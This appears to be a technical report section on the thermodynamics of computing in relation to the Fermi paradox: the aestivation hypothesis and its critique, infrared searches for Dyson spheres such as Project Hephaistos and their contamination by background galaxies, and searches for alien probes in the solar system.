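Some writers have used the physics of cold computing to explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of extraterrestrials. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury proposed that advanced civilizations move toward the edge of the Galaxy. They assumed that such civilizations come to value efficient information processing above nearly everything else. Starlight is weaker there, so solid objects are colder and can, in principle, compute more with each joule.

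In the outermost regions, the starlight falling on an object weakens as 1/R², where R is its distance from the Galaxy's center. The object's temperature to the fourth power is proportional to that light, so its temperature falls as 1/√R and the ideal efficiency rises as √R. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the Big Bang, limits the migration by keeping everything at 2.7 K or above unless a refrigerator cools it. The growing scarcity of matter for building computers also limits it. Ćirković and Bradbury expect compact civilizations, more like city-states than empires, that would be hard to detect from afar. They suggest that any probes such civilizations sent here would be in the Kuiper belt or among the comets beyond it.

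By their own figures, crossing the Galaxy seems to bring little benefit. They put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at less than twice that of the microwave background. A large black object between the stars here would settle at about 3.5 K, so moving it to the emptiest part of the universe would raise its ideal efficiency by less than 30 percent. Moving away from the Sun matters far more, because a black sheet facing the Sun at 50 AU is still at 47 K.

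### The aestivation hypothesis

Ćirković later helped to develop a related idea, in which civilizations wait for the universe to cool instead of moving somewhere colder. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that humans see no advanced civilizations because most of them are dormant. The hypothesis has six premises:

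1. *Some civilizations matured long before humanity.* Estimates of when Earth-like planets formed make this plausible, and a lead of a billion years would be ample.
2. *They can spread over large volumes and control the matter there.* Machines that copy themselves would make this possible.
3. *They have solved their coordination problems.* Otherwise some faction would start spending the resources early.
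4. *They can defend their territory while they wait.* Automated guards would have to keep out rivals and restrain young civilizations inside.
5. *At least some of them choose to wait.* The thermodynamic argument supplies their motive.
6. *Waiting is largely invisible.* Without this, the hypothesis could not explain why the sky looks empty.

Sandberg and colleagues consider the premises about early civilizations and expansion likely, but find those about coordination and defense hard to judge. The explanation requires every premise to hold, so doubt about any one of them makes the explanation less likely.

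The thermodynamic argument begins with the microwave background, which cools as the universe expands. In the far future, its temperature follows T = T₀e^(−Ht), where T₀ is today's temperature, H the expansion rate and t the time. After about 1.4 trillion years, it will fall below 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, the temperature of a faint radiation that theory predicts in an expanding universe like ours. That radiation sets a permanent minimum, so a civilization has no reason to wait forever. At this minimum, each joule can erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can at today's 2.7 K.

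Sandberg and colleagues argue that even a reversible computer, which in principle erases nothing, would benefit from waiting for the universe to cool, because every real memory accumulates errors and the machine must eventually erase bits to correct them.

A working computer heats itself above the background, so the usable gain can be much smaller than 10³⁰. They calculate three cases for a civilization that spreads its computers through a supercluster of galaxies and converts the ordinary matter there into energy. The table shows the gain in each case over spending the same energy at today's background temperature.

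| Limit on the civilization | Temperature | Power | Bits erased | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must finish before protons decay, in 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10⁹⁰ (calc.) | 4 × 10⁵ |
| Quantum effects limit its memory | 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 10⁹³ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Only the minimum temperature limits it | 10⁻³⁰ K | 10⁻⁷⁵ W | 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the proton-decay case, but its figures for power, temperature and duration imply about 10⁹⁰. The full gain of 10³⁰ requires a machine that pauses for about 100 quadrillion years after each erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider the 10⁻⁸ K case more realistic, but the machine would have to run for 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years. If protons decay in 10³³ years, they would be gone long before it finished.

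Astronomers can test the hypothesis, because civilizations saving matter for later should prevent its permanent loss, for instance by limiting the gas that galaxies blow into intergalactic space. They would have little reason to put out the stars, because stars convert less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Some might move whole galaxies to keep them from drifting out of reach, which would be conspicuous. Sandberg and colleagues take the absence of such engineering as evidence against civilizations that want to gather as much mass as possible.

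### Why waiting may be unnecessary

Charles Bennett, an IBM physicist who did much of the founding work on reversible computing, and his coauthors Hanson and Riedel reject the thermodynamic argument in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They accept that a civilization would gain by waiting if it had to put its waste entropy, or disorder, into the microwave background. But they argue that it could instead use any matter that is not yet in equilibrium, which the universe is full of.

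Suppose that a civilization has two bodies at different temperatures. A heat engine running between them can power a device that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder body. This continues until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S)/(k ln 2)

where S is the bodies' total entropy at the start and S_max their total entropy once they reach equilibrium. Two one-kilogram blocks of rock, at 400 and 100 K, could erase about 4 × 10²⁵ bits while settling at 250 K, if each absorbed 800 joules per kelvin. The background's temperature does not appear in the formula, so the civilization gains nothing by delaying. It also keeps the blocks' energy, which it can still use after the universe cools.

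A reason to wait appears only when the civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it into equilibrium. Then its only remaining resource is the difference in temperature between that matter and the background. For matter with heat capacity C at temperature T_R, and a background at T, the number of bits is

N = (C/(k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

When the cosmic background is very cold, the number of bits a civilization can erase with a given amount of energy grows roughly as 1/T, where T is the background temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed. But the universe is nowhere near that cold yet. Until it is, Bennett and colleagues argue, a civilization has reason to take control of more matter rather than lie dormant.

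Sandberg agreed that the critics had summarized the argument fairly. The critics acknowledge that their simple model leaves out features of an expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions. Sandberg and colleagues appear not to have published a reply. As it stands, the objection removes the main reason to think civilizations would choose to wait, though they might still wait for other reasons.

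The objection matters less for a facility in the Kuiper belt. Its operator could put waste heat into nearby ice for a while, but would eventually have to radiate it, and the radiator's temperature would then set the Landauer limit again. Running slowly could help more than running cold. Bennett and colleagues note that a reversible computer loses energy to something like friction, with the loss per step inversely proportional to the time the step takes. A thousand such machines, each running at a thousandth of the speed, could together do the same work as one at full speed while producing a thousandth of the frictional heat. They could not slow down indefinitely, because errors would build up over time and correcting them would release heat.

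## Searches for Dyson spheres by their waste heat

Astronomers have searched millions of stars and about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat from technology, but have confirmed none. The most promising recent candidates were seven stars identified in 2024, and at least three of them have turned out to have dusty galaxies behind them.

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for other civilizations by their waste heat in his 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. He reasoned that a technically advanced civilization would probably convert starlight into far-infrared radiation on a large scale, whether or not it tried to communicate. A Dyson sphere is a structure, or more plausibly a swarm of structures, that intercepts much of a star's light, uses the energy and re-emits it in the infrared. Nikolai Kardashev coined the name in 1964.

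The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A complete sphere around it at the Earth's distance would radiate all of that power from its outer surface at a temperature of 394 K. A sphere with a radius of 1.7 AU would be at 300 K, as warm as a data center's radiators. Dyson therefore suggested searching at around 10 microns, according to Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (2008).

A parsec is 3.26 light-years, or about 206,000 AU. A 300 K sphere around a Sun-like star 300 parsecs away would look as bright as a 1 GW facility 0.1 AU away.

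### Energy in and energy out

Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, and his colleagues describe a civilization's energy budget with four quantities, each a share of the starlight available to it:

α + ε = γ + ν

A civilization absorbs starlight (α) and generates energy in other ways (ε), for example in reactors. It emits waste heat (γ) and disposes of energy in other forms (ν), such as radio signals. Unless the civilization is storing energy, α + ε = γ + ν. A fifth quantity is the temperature of the waste heat.

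The same equation applies to the facilities described earlier. For a solar-powered computer, γ nearly equals α. A reactor adds ε, and a satellite that beams its power away has a large ν. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) predicts that γ will be much larger than ν for most civilizations, which is the main argument for searching for heat instead of messages. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) adds that waste heat does not indicate how efficiently a technology does its work, unless that work is transmitting signals.

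To predict what a telescope would record, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, start with a normal star. The sphere removes a share γ of the star's light, equally at every wavelength, and returns the same power as a blackbody at temperature T. At any wavelength, the brightness of star and sphere together, relative to the bare star, is

R = (1 − γ) + γ × [B(T)/T⁴] / [B(T_s)/T_s⁴]

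where B is the blackbody spectrum at that wavelength and T_s is the star's temperature. Dividing by the fourth power of temperature puts both spectra on the same total power. The table gives R for a star at 5,777 K, like the Sun, treated as a blackbody.

| Wavelength | γ = 0.1, sphere at 300 K | γ = 0.01, sphere at 300 K | γ = 0.1, sphere at 150 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
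| 3.4 microns | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 4.6 microns | 1.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 12 microns | 60 | 6.9 | 18 |
| 22 microns | 210 | 22 | 340 |

A sphere covering 1 percent of the star would dim it too little to stand out among the natural differences between stars, but would make it seven times as bright at 12 microns. The ratio of brightness at 12 and 22 microns gives the sphere's temperature, and the total excess then gives γ.

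Suazo and colleagues point out that the same model also describes a thin disk of dust around the star. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) suggests separating the two with infrared spectra. A sphere should have a smooth spectrum close to a blackbody's, whereas dust often shows features from silicate minerals. A smooth spectrum would still not prove that the source was artificial.

### From IRAS to whole galaxies

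Carl Sagan and Russell Walker calculated in 1966 that existing technology could detect Dyson spheres as far as 1,000 parsecs away, but warned that natural objects could look the same, according to Centauri Dreams. IRAS, which cataloged about 250,000 infrared sources, was the first survey able to test this across most of the sky.

Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched an atlas of about 11,000 sources measured by the IRAS spectrometer for spectra that matched a blackbody between 100 and 600 K. The spectrometer was sensitive enough to detect a complete sphere with the Sun's luminosity out to 300 parsecs, a volume containing about a million Sun-like stars. After Carrigan removed objects that resembled known kinds of dusty star, very few candidates remained, and all were ambiguous.

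He also set a limit from the brightness of the IRAS sources at 12, 25 and 60 microns. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) puts this limit at less than one in 10,000 sources, or fewer than about 25 in the whole catalog. Many of the sources IRAS found were young stars still surrounded by dust. According to OpenMind, Dyson later said the search had failed "because of the abundance of natural infrared sources."

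The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) applied the same reasoning to whole galaxies. A civilization that surrounded most of a galaxy's stars would shift the galaxy's light into the infrared. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) covers waste heat at 100 to 600 K. At those temperatures, a γ (waste heat as a fraction of starlight) near 1 would put most of the galaxy's output in the mid-infrared. Among about 100,000 galaxies that WISE had observed, the survey found none in which a civilization could be turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 that were bright enough in the infrared for that share to exceed 50 percent.

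Those 50 galaxies are not necessarily suspicious, because galaxies that form stars quickly are full of warm dust. The limit is also loose. A civilization using a tenth of its galaxy's starlight would add less infrared than dust does in many ordinary spiral galaxies, so this survey could not have distinguished it from dust.

### Seven candidates from five million stars

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial spheres around individual stars. Its first study examined more than 100 million stars using data from WISE and Gaia, a European satellite that measures the distances of stars. The study's upper limit on the share of stars with spheres depends on the spheres' temperature, coverage and distance, and is about one in 100,000 at its strictest. The study counted every star with enough excess infrared as a possible host, so the true share could be far lower,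 or zero.

In the second study, Suazo and colleagues looked for specific candidates. They started with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs and kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns. They compared each one with 220,745 models of a star with a sphere, in which the sphere was at 100 to 700 K and γ was at least 0.1. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well enough.

A neural network trained on images sorted by eye then removed stars that seemed to lie in dusty nebulae, leaving 5,732. Further tests rejected stars that flickered or emitted the light of hot hydrogen, both signs of youth, and stars with unreliable distances. Another 4,769 stars had infrared signals too weak to trust. The team examined images of the last 368 by eye and rejected 328 because another object's light was mixed with the star's, 29 because they had irregular shapes, and 4 because they were in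 nebulae.

All seven remaining candidates were M dwarfs, the small, cool stars that make up most of the stars in the Galaxy. The best-fitting model spheres had temperatures of 100 to 275 K. Dust disks bright enough to explain the excess infrared are almost unknown around M dwarfs, except around very young ones.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven candidates and three similar stars whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. Their masses, sizes and temperatures were normal for M dwarfs. Spectra of five of the ten showed no sign of youth, so a young star's disk was an unlikely explanation for their infrared signals. The fits are not very secure. For candidate F, the 2024 study gives a γ of 0.03 and a sphere at 137 K, while Korn and colleagues list 0.167 and 176 K.

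### Galaxies behind the stars

Radio surveys provided the first strong evidence against the candidates. In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found that three of the seven, A, B and G, had radio sources near them in the sky. M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves strong enough to detect. Sharper observations in 2025 showed that the source near G was the active center of a distant galaxy, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The star itself had no detectable radio emission.

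The galaxy was probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, in which dust around a giant black hole absorbs most of the visible light and re-emits the energy in the infrared. It is too faint for shallow optical surveys to detect but bright at 12 and 22 microns, where WISE has a resolution of about 6 and 12 arcseconds. WISE therefore blends the light of such a galaxy with that of a star in front of it, and the star appears to have the infrared excess that a Dyson sphere would produce.

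Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the heat attributed to the other candidates might also come from background galaxies. If it does, the center of the infrared emission should be slightly off the star's position, which Gaia measures very precisely. For candidate B, the 12-micron source was 2.8 arcseconds from the star but only 0.5 arcseconds from the radio source. For candidate C, it was 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that is probably a galaxy.

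The cases of B and C are convincing because of the match with a second object. The offsets alone would not have been conclusive, since Ren and colleagues also measured 155 ordinary M dwarfs and found that offsets of 2 or 3 arcseconds at 12 microns were common among them.

Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope settled two more cases. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report images and spectra of candidates D and E, each of which has a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from the star. Light from the galaxies has traveled for roughly 7 and 4 billion years, respectively. At 15 microns, the star supplies only about 2 percent of the combined light in D and 10 percent in E. Wherever the team could separate the star's light from the galaxy's, the star showed no clear excess. A 180 K sphere around either star would be less than about 0.01 arcseconds across, far too small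 for the telescope to separate from the star.

| Candidate | Sphere temperature in the fits | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away; suggestive |
| B | 275 K | Radio source that matches the position of the heat; strong |
| C | 187 K | Probable galaxy that matches the position of the heat; strong |
| D | 178 K | Galaxy in Webb images and spectra; confirmed |
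| E | 180 K | Galaxy in Webb images and spectra; confirmed |
| F | 137 or 176 K | Marginal |
| G | 100 K | Active galaxy in sharp radio images; confirmed |
| H, I, J (added later) | 99–130 K | Marginal for H and J; none for I |

Ren and colleagues had found no obvious contamination for candidate D, because the background galaxy was too closely aligned with the star to shift the blurred WISE image noticeably. A similar result for an unresolved candidate, such as I, is therefore weak evidence that its excess is real. Korn and colleagues now regard background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten candidates, and further observations are under way.

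Suazo and colleagues had considered such alignments and judged them too rare. They estimated that about 15,000 suitable galaxies lie in each steradian of sky (the whole sky is 12.6 steradians), so the chance of one within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. They therefore expected about two alignments among the 200,000 stars detected at 12 and 22 microns.

Zackrisson and colleagues identify the flaw in this calculation. A galaxy behind a star can itself cause the star to be selected, so the alignments have to be counted among all 5 million stars. That gives about 60 alignments, which is too high because many of the galaxies would have been seen in visible light and their stars rejected. Explaining all seven candidates requires at least 0.5 suitable galaxies per square degree. Known hot dust-obscured galaxies are less than a tenth as common, but astronomers have so far counted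 only the brighter ones. Fainter ones may well be numerous enough.

### Dyson spheres as computers

Hephaistos and earlier searches had to rely on guesses about how warm a sphere would be. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright (2023) asks what temperature would suit a sphere built to do work or to compute. A computing sphere radiates as much energy as it absorbs, so the resource it uses is the difference in entropy between the incoming light and the outgoing heat.

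Blackbody light of power L and temperature T carries entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T. Infrared therefore carries away far more entropy than the same power of starlight brings in, and erasing a bit uses up k ln 2 of the difference. The most bits that a complete sphere can erase per second is

N = (4/3) × (L / (k ln 2)) × (1/T − 1/T_s)

A colder sphere can erase more bits, but it has to be much larger. The table applies the formula to the Sun.

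| Sphere temperature | Radius | Most bits erased per second | Area relative to the 1,000 K sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.16 AU | 4.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 1 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 120 |
| 100 K | 16 AU | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 10,000 |
| 50 K | 62 AU | 1.1 × 10⁴⁸ | 160,000 |

Cooling the sphere from 1,000 to 50 K multiplies the computing by 24 but the area by 160,000. Material is scarce on this scale, since a shell 1 centimeter thick at 1 AU would need about as much mass as the Earth. Wright concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere, the opposite of what the aestivation hypothesis would suggest. According to the formula, computing per unit area peaks at three-quarters of the star's temperature, or about 4,300 K for the Sun. That is close to the melting points of the most heat-resistant solids known and far too hot for any known electronics, so the practical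 optimum is the hottest temperature at which the machinery can work.

Wright also examines the Matrioshka brain, a set of concentric shells of computers in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside. Robert Bradbury popularized the idea and named it after Russian nesting dolls. Wright finds little or no advantage in nesting for computers at the Landauer limit. By the formula, if an inner shell at 1,000 K heats an outer one at 300 K, the inner shell's computing is proportional to 1/1,000 − 1/5,777 and the outer shell's to 1/300 − 1/1,000. The sum is 1/300 − 1/5,777, which is what the outer shell could have done alone.

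This result assumes that a shell does not send heat back toward the star. Wright argues that optical circulators could in principle prevent such backflow, because they pass light forward from one port to the next but send returning light out through a third. He also considers machines without circulators and with lower efficiencies, and finds that a sphere's main properties change by at most a factor of a few.

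Nesting shells could help computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, as present chips do, because the amount they can compute depends on how much electricity they receive. With ideal heat engines, a single shell at 300 K could turn 95 percent of the Sun's light into electricity. Two shells, at 1,000 K and 300 K, could generate a total of 153 percent because the outer shell would reuse the inner shell's waste heat. But the inner shell would need chips that work at 1,000 K.

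If Wright is correct about small, hot spheres, Hephaistos may have searched for spheres at the wrong temperatures. The project's models stop at 700 K, and a sphere at 1,000 K emits most strongly at 2.9 microns.

### Lessons for hidden computers nearer home

Astronomers know how much sunlight reaches any point in the solar system, so the energy balance works better there than around other stars. For a distant star, they have to infer the missing light from how bright they think the star should be.

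Chance alignments are also easier to rule out for asteroids than for distant stars. A star stays in front of the same galaxy for years, but a main-belt asteroid typically moves about 30 arcseconds an hour against the background. It would move clear of a galaxy's 6-arcsecond blur in about 12 minutes, and a second exposure would show whether the heat had moved with it. A search could still repeat the mistake in the Hephaistos estimate, because selecting unusually warm asteroids would also select those that looked warm by chance. The expected number of these false detections would have to be calculated from all the asteroids surveyed.

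If a search could detect every Dyson sphere of a certain kind around N stars and finds none, the share of stars with such spheres is probably below 3/N. At that share, the chance of finding nothing, (1 − 3/N)^N, is about 5 percent. This limit helps astronomers estimate how common spheres are. The same method can set a limit on hidden computing facilities, but an inspector may need to know whether even one exists. A survey with a 90 percent chance of detecting any given facility would still miss a single one 10 percent of the time.

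The solar arrays of a million AI1 satellites would intercept about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's light, while the smallest sphere in the Hephaistos models intercepts 40 trillion times that share of its star's light. The failure to find Dyson spheres is therefore no evidence about whether gigawatt or even terawatt facilities exist around the Sun or any other star. A 1 GW facility at 0.1 AU can still look as bright as a complete sphere hundreds of parsecs away, because it is so much closer.

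These searches also assume that nobody is trying to hide. They assume that the heat radiates evenly in all directions, and they discard stars that vary, lie in nebulae or have close neighbors, because such stars produce most of the false alarms. An operator who knew these rules could hide a facility by placing it beside a natural source of heat. The Hephaistos team rejected 89 percent of the last 368 stars in its search because their light was mixed with another object's, and it would have rejected any real sphere among them too.

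## Searches for alien probes in the solar system

An alien probe sent to the solar system might be only a few meters across and use less power than a kettle, whereas a Dyson sphere would capture a noticeable share of a star's light. Astronomers have ruled out objects as small as such a probe in very few places, mainly around Earth-Moon Lagrange points, which keep pace with the Moon as it orbits Earth.

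### Bracewell's probe

Ronald Bracewell, a radio scientist at Stanford University, proposed looking for alien probes when others were starting to listen for radio signals from the stars. In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) argued that the nearest advanced civilization was probably more than 100 light-years away and had about a thousand suitable stars in range. Signaling them all would require a thousand transmitters, each far more powerful than a megawatt, running for many years. He thought the civilization would send a probe to each star instead.

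A Bracewell probe would be a small computer in space, orbiting in a star's habitable zone, drawing power from starlight and listening for radio. It would repeat any transmission it picked up, so people on Earth would hear an echo seconds or minutes later. Once they sent the echo back, the probe would start a conversation.

Radio operators reported delayed echoes in the 1920s. *Looking for Lurkers* (Benford, 2019) explains them as radio waves traveling along the Earth's magnetic field, but *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) still lists them as unexplained. Nobody has shown that a probe sent any of them.

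Bracewell imagined probes whose builders wanted contact. *If They Are Here, Where Are They?* also considers objects that their builders meant to hide. A broken or silent probe would not answer a radio call, so astronomers would have to find it by its light or heat.

### Photographing the Lagrange points

Two of the five Earth-Moon Lagrange points, L4 and L5, are on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of and behind the Moon. The Sun's pull makes the exact points unstable, but calculations show large stable orbits around them. Freitas and Valdes (1980), in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, reasoned that these orbits would be convenient parking places for a visiting spacecraft. In 1979, in what they called a preliminary search, they took 90 photographs with a 30-inch telescope in California and found nothing down to about magnitude 14. This rules out objects the size of the Skylab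 space station or larger at the positions they photographed, assuming the objects are as reflective as the Moon.

Valdes and Freitas (1983), in *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points*, made a much more extensive search using 137 photographic plates from a wide-field telescope in Arizona. They covered all five Earth-Moon Lagrangian points and the Sun-Earth L2 point, which is about 1.5 million km from the Earth on the side away from the Sun. Around the Earth-Moon L3, L4 and L5 points, they could have seen objects 1 to 3 meters across. They again found no probes.

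The observers shifted the telescope slightly halfway through many of the exposures to distinguish real objects from flaws in the photographic emulsion. A steadily shining object would then appear as two dots a known distance apart, while a flaw would appear only once. But a tumbling mirror that flashed once would also leave a single dot, so they would have rejected it as a flaw.

Their null result therefore covers objects that shone steadily and were there in 1981 and 1982. The size limits also assume the Moon's reflectivity, so an object a quarter as reflective would have to be twice as wide to be seen. An object exactly at Sun-Earth L2 would be even harder to find, because the Earth blocks about 85 percent of the sunlight there.

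### How much remains unsearched

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, ask how confident anyone can be that a region contains no probe after a search has found none. They consider probes 1 to 10 meters across whose builders made no special effort to hide them. Let s be the share of the region searched finely enough to show such a probe, and Θ the odds against a probe being there before the search. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the region is empty is then

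P = Θ / (Θ + 1 − s)

If a probe is as likely as not before any search, Θ is 1. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimate that people have searched 70 to 100 percent of the Earth this way, at most half of the Moon, at most a tenth of Mars, and at most a thousandth of the asteroid and Kuiper belts. By the formula, the Earth is at least 77 percent likely to be free of probes, the Moon at most 67 percent, Mars at most 53 percent, and the belts at most 50.03 percent. Searching the belts has therefore barely changed the initial probability of 50 percent.

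The formula supports the conclusion that existing searches cannot exclude probes, but it is not evidence that probes exist. The 50 percent figure for the belts is just the starting assumption. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a probe would be 99.9 percent sure, before any search, that the belts were empty. The formula also assumes that a probe is equally likely to be anywhere in a region, and that anyone who photographs a probe recognizes it.

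On the Moon, recognizing a probe would be harder than photographing one. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu note that a 10-meter spacecraft and a 10-meter boulder would look alike in orbital photographs, and suggest checking for odd temperatures or minerals. Benford is more confident, because orbiters have photographed nearly the whole surface at about 1 meter and teams have examined the images. But a complete map at half a meter per pixel would contain about 150 trillion pixels, and a 1-meter probe would fill about four.

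### Lurkers on companion asteroids

Benford uses the word "lurker" for a hidden robotic probe that may or may not answer a signal. He suggests looking for lurkers on co-orbital asteroids, which take as long as the Earth to orbit the Sun. Some stay near the Earth for centuries. Co-orbital asteroids would give a probe raw materials, a firm anchor and a regular close view of the planet.

His favorite target is Kamoʻoalewa, an asteroid 40 to 100 meters across that comes within about 5.2 million km of Earth. He proposes taking its spectrum and looking for the sharp changes in radar echo that flat metal surfaces produce. According to *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), no planetary radar had observed any of the co-orbitals. China launched the Tianwen-2 spacecraft toward Kamoʻoalewa in May 2025 to collect samples.

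These orbits are poor places to leave a probe for a very long time. Benford cites a mean stay of 330,000 years, less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's age, and Kamoʻoalewa settled into its present path only about a century ago. An ancient probe would have had to move between asteroids or arrive recently. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) lists many other proposed hiding places, from tight orbits around the Sun to the Kuiper belt, and argues that favoring any one of them requires assuming what the probe is for.

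The table gives the smallest objects each search could have found. *A CCD search for Lagrangian asteroids of the Earth-Sun system* could detect faint objects around the points 60 degrees ahead of and behind the Earth in its orbit, but its images covered only about a third of a square degree.

| Region | Size excluded, or share searched | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Earth-Moon L3, L4 and L5 | 1–3 m | Valdes and Freitas |
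| Near the Moon, including L1 and L2 | 3–30 m, or about double if moving with the Moon | Valdes and Freitas |
| Sun-Earth L2 | 20–40 m | Valdes and Freitas |
| Sun-Earth L4 and L5 | About 350 m for dark asteroids, in a small sample of the area | *A CCD search for Lagrangian asteroids of the Earth-Sun system* |
| Moon's surface | At most half searched for 1–10 m objects by 2011; nearly all photographed at about 1 m by 2019 | Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu; Benford |
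| Surface of Mars | At most a tenth searched for 1–10 m objects | Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu |
| Surfaces of co-orbital asteroids | Nothing excluded | Benford |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | At most a thousandth searched for 1–10 m objects | Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu |

### Three objects under suspicion

The Spacewatch survey found 1991 VG, an object roughly 10 meters across, in November 1991. Its orbit around the Sun was so like the Earth's that astronomers suspected it was an old rocket stage, but they could not match it to a launch. The astronomer Duncan Steel suggested in 1995 that it might be an alien probe. Astronomers have since found other small natural bodies on similar orbits. They observed 1991 VG again in 2017, and orbit calculations published in 2018 showed no need to assume an artificial origin.

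Measuring an object's drift in sunlight would settle whether it is artificial. This measurement helped to identify 2020 SO as a rocket stage. A spectrum showing paint or metal would also settle the question.

ʻOumuamua, discovered in October 2017, was the first known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. As it left, it had a small acceleration that gravity could not explain, about 5 × 10⁻⁶ meters per second squared at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Telescopes detected no gas or dust that could have pushed it. Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb of Harvard University proposed that it was a thin artificial sail pushed by sunlight. Such a sail would need an area of 0.5 to 1 square meters per kilogram of mass, somewhat more than SpaceX's AI1 satellite has. Other astronomers have proposed natural explanations, including hydrogen escaping from ice, which those telescopes could have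 missed.

A close-up image or a direct detection of escaping gas could have shown whether ʻOumuamua was a sail or an icy body, but it is now too far away for either. The Spitzer Space Telescope observed it for about 30 hours at 4.5 microns and detected nothing above 0.3 microjanskys. At a distance of about 2 AU, that rules out 300 K radiators giving off more than about 5 megawatts, but a computer that produced less heat or had colder radiators could have been aboard.

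The case for alien technology is much weaker for 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object. After the ATLAS survey found it in July 2025, Loeb again suggested that it might be technology. But telescopes recorded a cloud of dust and gas around it, rich in carbon dioxide, as expected of a comet. To test for an engine, astronomers can compare the momentum that escaping gas carries away each second with the object's mass times its extra acceleration. A large mismatch would need another explanation, while a match would rule out a significant engine but not a small, inactive probe on the surface.

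### Flashes on plates from before Sputnik

The longest-running current dispute is about dots on photographic plates from the Palomar Observatory in California, taken in the 1950s before the first satellite launch. One red plate from April 12, 1950 shows nine starlike dots within about 10 arcminutes. They are missing from a blue plate taken half an hour earlier and a red one taken six days later. *A bright triple transient that vanished within 50 minutes* (2023) describes three more dots from July 19, 1952. Beatriz Villarroel, an astronomer at the Nordita institute in Stockholm, and her colleagues suspect that many such dots come from sunlight glinting off objects in high orbits.

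Scientific American reports Villarroel's suggestion that the objects were stationary, possibly in geostationary orbit, because lower objects would have left streaks. A geostationary object would also leave a streak, because the telescope follows the stars and the object drifts past them at 15 arcseconds a second. In a 50-minute exposure, its trail would be 12.5 degrees long. It could leave a dot only if it flashed for about a tenth of a second. To look like a magnitude 16 star in the full exposure, the flash would have to reach about magnitude 5. A flat mirror about 15 centimeters on a side could produce that flash from geostationary orbit, but only if it happened to reflect the Sun straight at the telescope.

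Hambly and Blair (2024), in *On the nature of apparent transient sources*, argue that the nine dots are flaws. The dots are sharper than star images, and a classifier trained on known stars, galaxies and spurious spots classified all nine as spurious, with probabilities from 62 to 99 percent. A neighboring plate had more than 100 similar spots that were absent from the first plate. They suspect the flaws arose when technicians copied the plates onto glass. Villarroel, Solano and Marcy (2025), in *On the Image Profiles of Transients in the Palomar Sky Survey*, reply that a brief flash should look sharper than a star, because the atmosphere and tracking errors blur a star throughout a long exposure.

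Yang and Villarroel (2026), in *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, report that all nine dots are on the original 1950 glass plate, so copying did not create them. But the person who examined the plate attributed them to flaws in the emulsion, which are common in their corner of the plate. For the 1952 event, Yang and Villarroel compared a copy at Harvard with published scans that they treat as scans of the original. According to Hambly and Blair, those scans came from glass copies, all derived from one intermediate copy, so the comparison does not rule out a copying flaw.

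The shape of the dots could show whether light made them. Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, finds that transient dots on plates from another telescope have the same comet-like distortion that the telescope's optics give to stars. Flaws in the emulsion would not be expected to have that distortion. The result is evidence that light made the dots on those plates, but not necessarily the ones on Palomar's, and Busko says it does not establish where the light came from.

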